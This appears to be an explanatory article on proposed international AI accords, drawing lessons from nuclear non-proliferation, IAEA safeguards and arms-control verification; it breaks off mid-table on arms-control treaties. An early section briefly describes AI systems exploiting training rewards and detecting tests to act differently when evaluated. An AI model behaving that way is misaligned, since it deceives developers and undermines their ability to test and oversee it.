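# International accords on AI safety research and AI monopolies: what nuclear and arms-control treaties teach

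## The problem an AI accord is meant to solve

An international accord on artificial intelligence is an agreement between states about how far and how fast they will develop advanced AI, and with what precautions. It can be anything from a joint declaration to a binding treaty. Proposals for such accords multiplied in 2023, and many borrow from the treaties and inspection agencies that states created to contain nuclear weapons. Two fears motivate them. One is that companies and countries racing to build more powerful AI will leave too little time to make it safe. The other is that the winner of the race will gain a monopoly on a technology that would let it dominate everyone else.

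The proposals deal mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on huge amounts of data, which takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Engineers count compute in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and the total FLOP of a training run is a rough proxy for the finished model's capabilities. Much of the debate is about superintelligence, meaning future AI that would surpass the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

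### Too little time, and one winner

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on testing whether they do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why this is hard. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers reward a system for good behavior. The reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Developers also see what a system does but not why, and many different goals can produce the same behavior in training. Tests are less reliable than they look because frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes act differently. It is unclear how much danger this creates. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely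 confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race makes the problem worse in two ways. First, competitors shift people and chips from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable. Second, if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, the methods that controlled one generation may fail on the next, with very little time to find new ones. These risks explain the interest in pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement titled "Pacing the frontier" from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies.

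The fear of monopoly starts from the claim that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." Such dominance would require AI to defeat nuclear deterrence and to improve in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. Both conditions are in dispute. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that others expect espionage would soon erase any lead.

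In this debate, "monopoly" can mean control of advanced AI by a single company, a single state or a single international project. A company monopoly would give a few executives power over their own government as well as their competitors. A state monopoly is what rival states fear most. Some proposals recommend an international monopoly as the solution to the other two. These categories overlap in practice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which races broke out between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. Katzke and Futerman add that if one state won the race, whichever company, project leader or security agency controlled the system would have the same decisive advantage over its fellow citizens as the state had over its rivals, and a coup would become far more likely.

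Slowing AI development and preventing a monopoly can conflict. If an accord let every developer raise the capability of its models by the same percentage each year, the race would slow, but whoever led when the accord was signed would keep the lead for as long as it held. A fixed ceiling would let developers who were behind keep improving until they reached it, though the leader would still have more chips and more experience when the ceiling was lifted.

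The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal, would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. According to one of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. A state that is behind in AI could see a general slowdown the same way. Spreading frontier AI to more companies and countries weakens the monopoly but adds competitors to the race.

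### The race as a game

The usual objection to any accord is that if we don't build the technology, our rivals will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this objection treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, and that this is the wrong model. A small example illustrates the disagreement. Two states each choose to restrain their AI development or to race, without knowing the other's choice. Higher numbers are better.

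| What the two states do | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, 1 for the other |

In the first game, a state that expects its rival to hold back gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If it expects the rival to race, it gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 2, although they would each get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, since each side gains by breaking it.

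The second game lowers the lone racer's payoff to 2.5, because the race itself may end in loss of control over the AI. A state that expects the other to show restraint now does better by doing the same (3 against 2.5), while a state that expects the other to race still does better by racing (2 against 1). Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual racing, and the outcome depends on what each state believes about the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. The idea is an old one in the study of arms races. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts how the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed the security dilemma, in which one state's defenses alarm another, as both this kind of game and the first.

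Which game are the United States and China in? Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out where the boundary lies. In their basic model, exactly one of two countries is first to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first country receives A and the second receives B. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost c on both, for the added danger. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

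(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game when the left side is smaller than c. The left side is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating alone, multiplied by the gap between first and second prize. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, it comes to 2. A danger that costs 1 leaves the countries in the prisoner's dilemma, and a danger that costs 3 puts them in the assurance game.

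Mutual racing stays stable in this model however large c becomes, because the model assumes that one accelerating country already exposes both to the full cost and a second adds nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the danger depends on how careful the winner was. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused. The paper's formulas yield two thresholds for a winner-takes-all race between evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. A state will match its rival's pause only if loss of control is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It will pause while its rival races only if loss of control is at least about 8.9 times as bad. The two states are in the assurance game when the ratio falls between those thresholds.

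In the same model, when one state is clearly ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that being behind similarly pushed players toward unsafe development.

Nobody can measure these losses and prizes. The 15 percent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, and two of the seven people who built the model work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The models are more useful for showing the conditions restraint would require than for predicting that it will hold.

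Beliefs about the rival matter as much as the payoffs, and those beliefs may be wrong. President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A month later, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### What the game implies for verification

Verification means the methods parties use to check that others keep an accord. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by cheating whenever it can hide it, so inspectors would have to catch nearly every violation and penalties would have to follow. In the assurance game, a state does not want to cheat on a partner who is holding back, so it needs only enough confidence that the partner is doing so.

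In the second game above, if the rival restrains itself with probability p, restraint is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is therefore the better choice when p is above two-thirds. The required probability falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with mutual racing. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and a state that restrains itself alone gets 0. With those numbers, a state needs only a little over 11 percent confidence that its rival will restrain itself. They conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" and still support an accord.

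Another of their examples shows why a cautious government might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, racing looks like the smaller risk. Inspections that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the choice, even if no one's values changed.

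All of this assumes that both states see the danger in roughly the same way. Suppose one government accepts the payoff of 2.5, but the other thinks loss of control is unlikely and still expects 4. The second will race regardless of what the first does, and the first will race because it knows this. Better inspection cannot solve this problem, but shared evidence about the danger might, which is one argument for including alignment research in an accord alongside limits. Such disagreement is also a reason to doubt Katzke and Futerman's further claim that an accord between rational states would hardly need enforcement.

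How well restraint holds also depends on time. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in any of which artificial general intelligence might arrive and end the game. A state that cheats in one round risks losing its partner's cooperation in later rounds, but that threat is weak if the game is likely to end soon. Restraint is easiest to sustain while both sides think they have many rounds left, provided that steady development gives them better results in the meantime than mutual racing.

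The other condition is how much more the winner gets than the loser. In both models, a smaller gap makes racing less tempting. If the loser in Roussel and colleagues' model keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, the threshold for matching a rival's pause falls from about 1.6 to about 0.8. The two aims of an accord conflict when a slowdown keeps the leader ahead, but they can also support each other, because a credible promise to share the benefits of AI gives everyone less reason to race.

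### How the nuclear comparison entered AI policy

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. On May 22, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Under their proposal, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute. Tracking compute and energy use would help the authority find such projects. Less capable models would be exempt.

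The same post offered two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many existing efforts, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year. A joint project would create an international monopoly, while a growth limit would tend to preserve the existing order, in which OpenAI was a leader.

Three weeks later, at a press briefing on June 12, UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the comparison and favored an AI agency inspired by the IAEA (United Nations, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He liked that the IAEA was built on expert knowledge and had some regulatory functions, "even if limited," and he stressed that only member states could create such a body. On July 18, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, he said the models for a new UN entity could also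 include the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a scientific body (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). He also noted that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world leaving very little trace.

### Treaties, declarations and company agreements

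People who call for an "agreement" on AI may have very different instruments in mind. One is a treaty, which binds states in law. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty for AI. Under its closing articles, states sign the treaty and then ratify it through their own national procedures. The articles also set out how the treaty enters into force, how parties settle disputes and how a state may withdraw. Ratification is slow, and it gives domestic opponents a chance to block the treaty.

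A political declaration states what governments intend but creates no legal duty. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged serious risks from frontier AI and the need to cooperate on them, but none accepted a limit on what it could build. Governments can agree on such texts quickly and revise them easily, which has some value in a fast-moving field. Guterres made this point at his June briefing, saying that norms set today might be outdated tomorrow and that codes of conduct would have to serve some of the functions of law.

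Agreements between companies are a third instrument, and OpenAI proposed starting with them. Companies would voluntarily adopt parts of what a future agency might require, and individual countries would then turn those parts into rules. Such agreements reach the organizations that train the models. But they cover only the companies that join, and any of those can leave when a competitor pulls ahead, which is the situation the agreement is meant to handle. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), international coordination by 2024 had concentrated on defining risks and setting voluntary standards. In terms of the assurance game, governments had begun to tell one another that they saw a danger, but they did not yet have a way to check who was showing restraint.

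## How the nuclear non-proliferation regime works

The nuclear institutions that AI proposals borrow from center on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects members' nuclear plants. Countries that export nuclear equipment have added their own rules, and the great powers have backed the system with alliances and sanctions. Together these make up the non-proliferation regime. It addresses a version of the assurance game, in which many states would forgo nuclear weapons if they could trust their neighbors to do the same.

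### The bargain in the treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. A nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries meet that definition: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other country must join as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India first tested a device in 1974, so it would have to disarm to join.

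Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Article II bars the other members from accepting nuclear weapons, building them or seeking help in building them. Neither article limits how many weapons the five may build for themselves.

Article III obliges non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though they have volunteered some facilities for inspection. In return for forgoing nuclear weapons and accepting inspections, the other members get two promises. Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending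 the arms race and on disarmament.

The treaty is more precise about inspections than about disarmament. A state that joins must start safeguards talks with the IAEA by the day it joins, and the resulting agreement must take effect within 18 months. Article VI, which covers disarmament, has no deadline, no inspector and no measure of progress. This is one reason for the long-running complaint that the treaty is unequal.

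On paper, leaving the treaty is easy. Under Article X, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. Amending the treaty is much harder, because it requires a majority of the parties that includes all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the IAEA's board. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

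Articles IV and X together leave a gap in the treaty. A member may legally enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, learn everything it needs for a weapons program, and then give notice that it is withdrawing.

### What inspectors count

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of records, seals, cameras and inspections. They track nuclear material because it is the hardest part of a bomb to get. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons. Enrichment plants typically raise this to about 4 percent for power stations. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, the grade that weapons are thought to require. Bombs can also use plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and is extracted from the spent fuel at reprocessing plants.

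The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
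| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These conversion times are part of a state's breakout time, the time a party needs, once it starts to cheat, to reach what an accord forbids. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the pessimistic assumptions behind them: the state already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes, and has finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Under those conditions, inspectors should have roughly the conversion time to detect a diversion.

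In practice the match is loose. According to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), the agency aims to detect the sudden removal of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, and a gradual removal within a year of its start. Even the one-month goal is longer than the one to three weeks listed in the table for compounds.

### From declaration to material balance

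A state must tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant, and later supply the plant's layout, the quantities and forms of nuclear material, and the route the material will take. The IAEA uses this information to divide the plant into material balance areas, zones in which it can measure all the material that enters and leaves. The operator keeps accounts for each area, and the state reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, weigh containers and take samples.

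At an ordinary power reactor the fuel comes in solid assemblies, so inspectors can count them, and a missing one is a sign of trouble. Plants that process powders and liquids are harder. There the IAEA calculates "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel and ships 7,900 kg. By its records, it should end the year with 600 kg. If the operator measures only 560 kg, 40 kg is unaccounted for, which is five significant quantities.

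A discrepancy in the plutonium accounts may also have an innocent cause. Powder sticks in the cracks and pores of equipment, and plutonium in scrap and waste is hard to measure. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1 percent in a reprocessing plant's material balance. On 8,000 kg of plutonium that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a discrepancy of 40 kg is well within the normal range.

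How large a discrepancy should set off an alarm? The IAEA's expert advisers recommend at least a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5 percent of the time. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a 5 percent false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. For a diversion to cross that threshold 95 percent of the time, it has to be larger by the same amount again:

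2 × 1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. If a state took 8 kg, the alarm would sound about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than if the state had taken nothing. Kuperman and colleagues report a similar figure, 246 kg, for a plant that processes 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. They add that the IAEA acknowledged it could not meet its advisers' standard and adopted a weaker one based on what its instruments could detect.

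Lowering the threshold would catch more diversions, but it would also cause more false alarms, each of which interrupts the plant's operation. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many may ignore them or switch the system off.

Much of the difficulty comes from scale, because the error in plutonium accounting grows with the size of the plant while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. CNIC's *Data*, an account of Japan's plutonium stocks in 2004 by a Japanese anti-nuclear group, reports that the Tokai plant separated 259 kg that year. With the same 1 percent error, accountants there could reliably detect only losses of about 8.5 kg or more, which is close to one significant quantity. CNIC also notes that small discrepancies can add up to a significant quantity over several years.

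More frequent accounting would make smaller losses detectable. If the 8,000 kg plant took inventory every week, only about 154 kg would pass through in each period, and the same calculation gives a detectable loss of about 5 kg. Marvin Miller of MIT showed in 1990 that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, so operators would have to measure the material while it was moving through the pipes. The benefit would depend on how accurately they could measure it.

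### Seals, cameras and inspections

Other measures fill part of the gap. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved it. Neither has to measure the contents. Some reprocessing plants have seals on their tanks of liquid plutonium and cameras over the pools of spent fuel. But Kuperman and colleagues note that cameras and seals cannot cover many of the pipes, valves and pumps inside such a plant.

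Seals also allow inspectors to resume tracking nuclear material after an interruption. As of June 2026, the IAEA had been unable to inspect the Iranian sites affected by the previous year's war (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026). Its head, Rafael Grossi, said the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether material was missing (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

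The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). A state that wanted to hide a diversion could falsify its records, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. Short-notice random inspections make these tricks riskier because the state has less time to prepare.

Several imperfect checks can together make a good one. Suppose, for illustration, that accounting, seals and surprise inspections each had a 50 percent chance of catching a particular diversion. If they worked independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5 percent. Their independence is doubtful, because a government that controls the whole plant can try to defeat all three at once. Still, in an assurance game the inspectors don't need to catch every diversion.

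Inspection also conflicts with commercial secrecy. In 2004 IAEA inspectors found large parts of Brazil's Resende enrichment plant hidden behind walls and coverings, which Brazil wanted in order to protect proprietary technology. The two sides agreed on terms for a visit later that year. Brazil had already given up its pursuit of nuclear weapons, so a refusal to show equipment does not prove cheating.

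### Who decides that a state has cheated

The IAEA's staff evaluate the evidence and draw a conclusion about each state. Disputed cases go to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. On June 10, 2026, for example, the board passed a resolution telling Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*).

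The IAEA's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) emphasizes that the agency can inspect, evaluate and recommend but cannot punish. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Its five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT, can each veto sanctions, so a violator friendly with one of them may escape penalties.

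### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The checks described so far depend on what a state declares. Iraq was a member of the NPT and had accepted safeguards, but it also had a covert nuclear weapons program, which special UN inspection teams destroyed after the 1991 Gulf War. Carl Robichaud, who makes grants for work on nuclear risk, describes this case in a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk and adds that the IAEA also discovered secret plutonium extraction in Romania and North Korea in the 1990s. More accurate accounting would not have solved this problem, because an undeclared plant has no accounts to check.

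The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform program that distinguished whether a state's declaration was correct from whether it was complete. The agency could pursue some of the reforms under its existing powers. Others needed new legal authority from states, so it adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997.

A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must report on activities that ordinary safeguards leave out, such as uranium mining. It must also give inspectors access to more places to look for undeclared nuclear material and activities. If the IAEA finds no sign of these or of diversion, it can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999.

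The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and its coverage is incomplete. According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024, and 137 of those also had the protocol, a number that rose to 138 by the end of June 2025. For 2024, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 states. For 61 others, it could reach that conclusion only about the material they had declared. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan as having neither instrument at the end of 2024.

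States that earn the broader conclusion can get lighter inspections at their declared plants. The reasoning is that diverted material would have to go to a secret facility for further processing, and the IAEA has found no sign of one. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that the agency can find every secret facility or rule out a state sending the material abroad. If they are right, the lighter inspections offered as a reward for accepting the protocol weaken the older checks.

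### Controls on nuclear exports

Besides safeguards on countries that use nuclear technology, the regime includes export controls on countries that sell it. Under Article III, no party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. Because the treaty defines a non-nuclear-weapon state by the 1967 date, the rule also covers sales to countries that never joined.

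The article doesn't list the equipment it covers, so in 1974 exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of items whose sale triggers safeguards. India's nuclear test that year led the main exporters to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets guidelines for sensitive exports. The guidelines are voluntary and take effect when governments write them into national law. A company must then get its own government's permission to export a listed item.

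Robichaud credits these controls with making a bomb more expensive, slower and riskier to build, but they did not make it impossible. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a sophisticated smuggling network despite them, although Robichaud thinks the system held up surprisingly well.

Export controls also conflict with the treaty's promise to share technology. Starting in the 1950s, the United States spread civilian nuclear facilities widely through its Atoms for Peace program. Robichaud notes that this trade accelerated the spread of the ability to make bomb fuel. An accord that offers technology in return for restraint can therefore help its members gain the ability to build what they have promised not to build.

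### How well it has worked

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters in the 1960s expected many more. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. A month earlier, his defense secretary had given him a secret study that named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel as likely candidates for the next decade.

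Of those eight, China, India, Israel and South Africa built nuclear weapons. None of them was an NPT member when it built its first one. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. Robichaud counts only three new nuclear powers since 1974: Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in return for economic and security assistance.

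It is much harder to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Robichaud lists six countries that stayed out at first and had weapons programs or were keeping the option open: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Four of the six built a bomb. Among the non-nuclear-weapon states that joined, only North Korea did, and it announced its withdrawal before its first test. The treaty could explain this difference, but the same pattern would appear if the treaty had no effect and states joined only when they had already decided against the bomb.

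Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier." It had weak verification, and France and China stayed out at first. He gives much of the credit for limiting proliferation to arrangements that developed around the treaty, in which the United States protected allies that gave up nuclear ambitions and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions among its own allies. He also cites archival work by the historian Jonathan Hunt suggesting that bargains within the alliances, as well as the public bargain in the treaty, restrained regional powers.

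Security guarantees only partly explain why the four candidates that abstained did not build nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and Australia were American allies, so the promise of protection could have replaced a bomb of their own. Sweden was neutral and had no such formal promise, yet it also gave up its program. This suggests that some states decided nuclear weapons were not worth having even without a guarantee.

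Robichaud's main conclusion is that most countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and chose not to build it. He thinks a shared norm against acquiring it may have mattered more than security guarantees, export controls or threats. These causes also reinforced one another. Security guarantees reduce a country's need for a bomb, export controls and possible sanctions make it harder and riskier to pursue one, and inspections reassure its neighbors. His essay is a historical argument, not a statistical test, and does not show how much each cause contributed. But it makes it hard to believe that the treaty alone could have produced the same result.

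The regime did far less to restrain the countries that already had nuclear weapons. According to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 of them aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's parties meet about every five years to review how it is working. By tradition they try to adopt a final document by consensus, so any one of them can block it. The eleventh conference ended on May 22, 2026 without agreement. It was the third in a row to fail, which had never happened before (Elbahtimy, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, 2026).

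The immediate cause was a line in the final draft that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected to the removal of an earlier condemnation of US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the document to the parties.

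Similar disputes caused the two previous conferences to fail. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences cannot ignore regional issues but should not focus on them.

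Disarmament was the other obstacle to agreement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war in Iran and the five nuclear-weapon states' resistance to serious disarmament talks. The five disagreed about much else, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of the removed passages, including criticism of growing arsenals and references to a successor to New START, the expired treaty that had limited American and Russian weapons. Without those passages, the document would have placed little burden on the five, but they still could not get it adopted.

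Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out afterwards that the failure did not change anyone's legal duties. Safeguards agreements stayed in force, and the IAEA's board, which can act by majority vote, passed its resolution on Iran less than three weeks later. But Nakamitsu also warned the five nuclear-weapon states that if they neglected disarmament, they should not assume others would keep their side of the bargain. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) argues that states still strongly support the treaty in words but have been weak in following through. In November, six months after the conference, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain. The next review conference is due in 2031.

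## How rivals have limited nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but it does not limit the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes. The United States and the Soviet Union limited theirs through separate treaties, beginning in 1972. Two other treaties ban chemical and biological weapons for every country that joins. Under all these treaties, hostile powers give up weapons they have or could build, and each must judge whether the others are doing the same.

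### Counting launchers from space

The first limits came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty restricting missile defenses and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, from the Heritage Foundation, quotes the interim agreement's ban on starting to build more fixed, land-based launchers (in practice, underground silos) for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after July 1, 1972.

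According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the SALT treaties counted launchers, such as missile silos, because nobody could verify the number of warheads without on-site inspections, which Moscow refused. Satellites can photograph a silo, which is large and cannot move, but a warhead fits inside the nose of a missile. Some American arms-control officials had argued as early as 1965 that limits on launchers could work, according to a declassified study from the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs US spy satellites.

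Counting launchers also closed a loophole. The US Congressional Research Service (1982) warned that cutting missiles without dismantling their launchers would leave empty silos and submarine tubes where a cheater could secretly deploy extra missiles.

Each side checked the limits with national technical means, which were its own satellites, radars and electronic sensors operating from outside the other's territory. Both would have spied this way without a treaty, but Soviet spokesmen had called satellite spying unlawful as late as 1960. In the 1972 SALT agreements, both governments accepted it as legitimate and promised not to interfere with it or conceal their forces from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that the two governments did not define interference.

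Limits on launchers left a serious gap, since either side could put more warheads on each missile without adding launchers, and both did. SALT II, signed in 1979, restricted the characteristics of weapons as well as their numbers, so satellites had to be able to tell similar weapons apart. Bombers that could carry nuclear cruise missiles, for example, had to look different from bombers that could not. The treaty also banned encrypting data from missile flight tests when encryption would impede verification, but the country running the test decided which data the ban covered. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and as a result the US Senate never ratified the treaty.

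### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It let each side send inspectors to the other's territory to watch the missiles being destroyed. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Inspectors first inventoried the other side's missiles, 30 to 90 days after the INF Treaty took effect. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* describes how each country then blew up its missiles or cut them in half. American inspectors watched every Soviet elimination, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. But the warheads survived, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that both countries could reuse them on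 weapons the treaty did not cover.

To stop new missiles from replacing the old ones, each country also stationed up to 30 inspectors outside a former missile plant in the other, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. They checked vehicles leaving the gate. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the legal SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors could still distinguish them by measuring the neutrons they gave off, because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads.

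Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, but its missile ban remained in force. The United States later concluded that Russia had developed and deployed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied the violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Continued inspections might not have caught the missile, because they covered the sites and factories used for older missiles.

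### From estimated warheads to actual ones

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited long-range weapons and extended the limits to their warheads. Two more treaties followed, and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) compares their terms.

| | START (1991) | Moscow Treaty (2002) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
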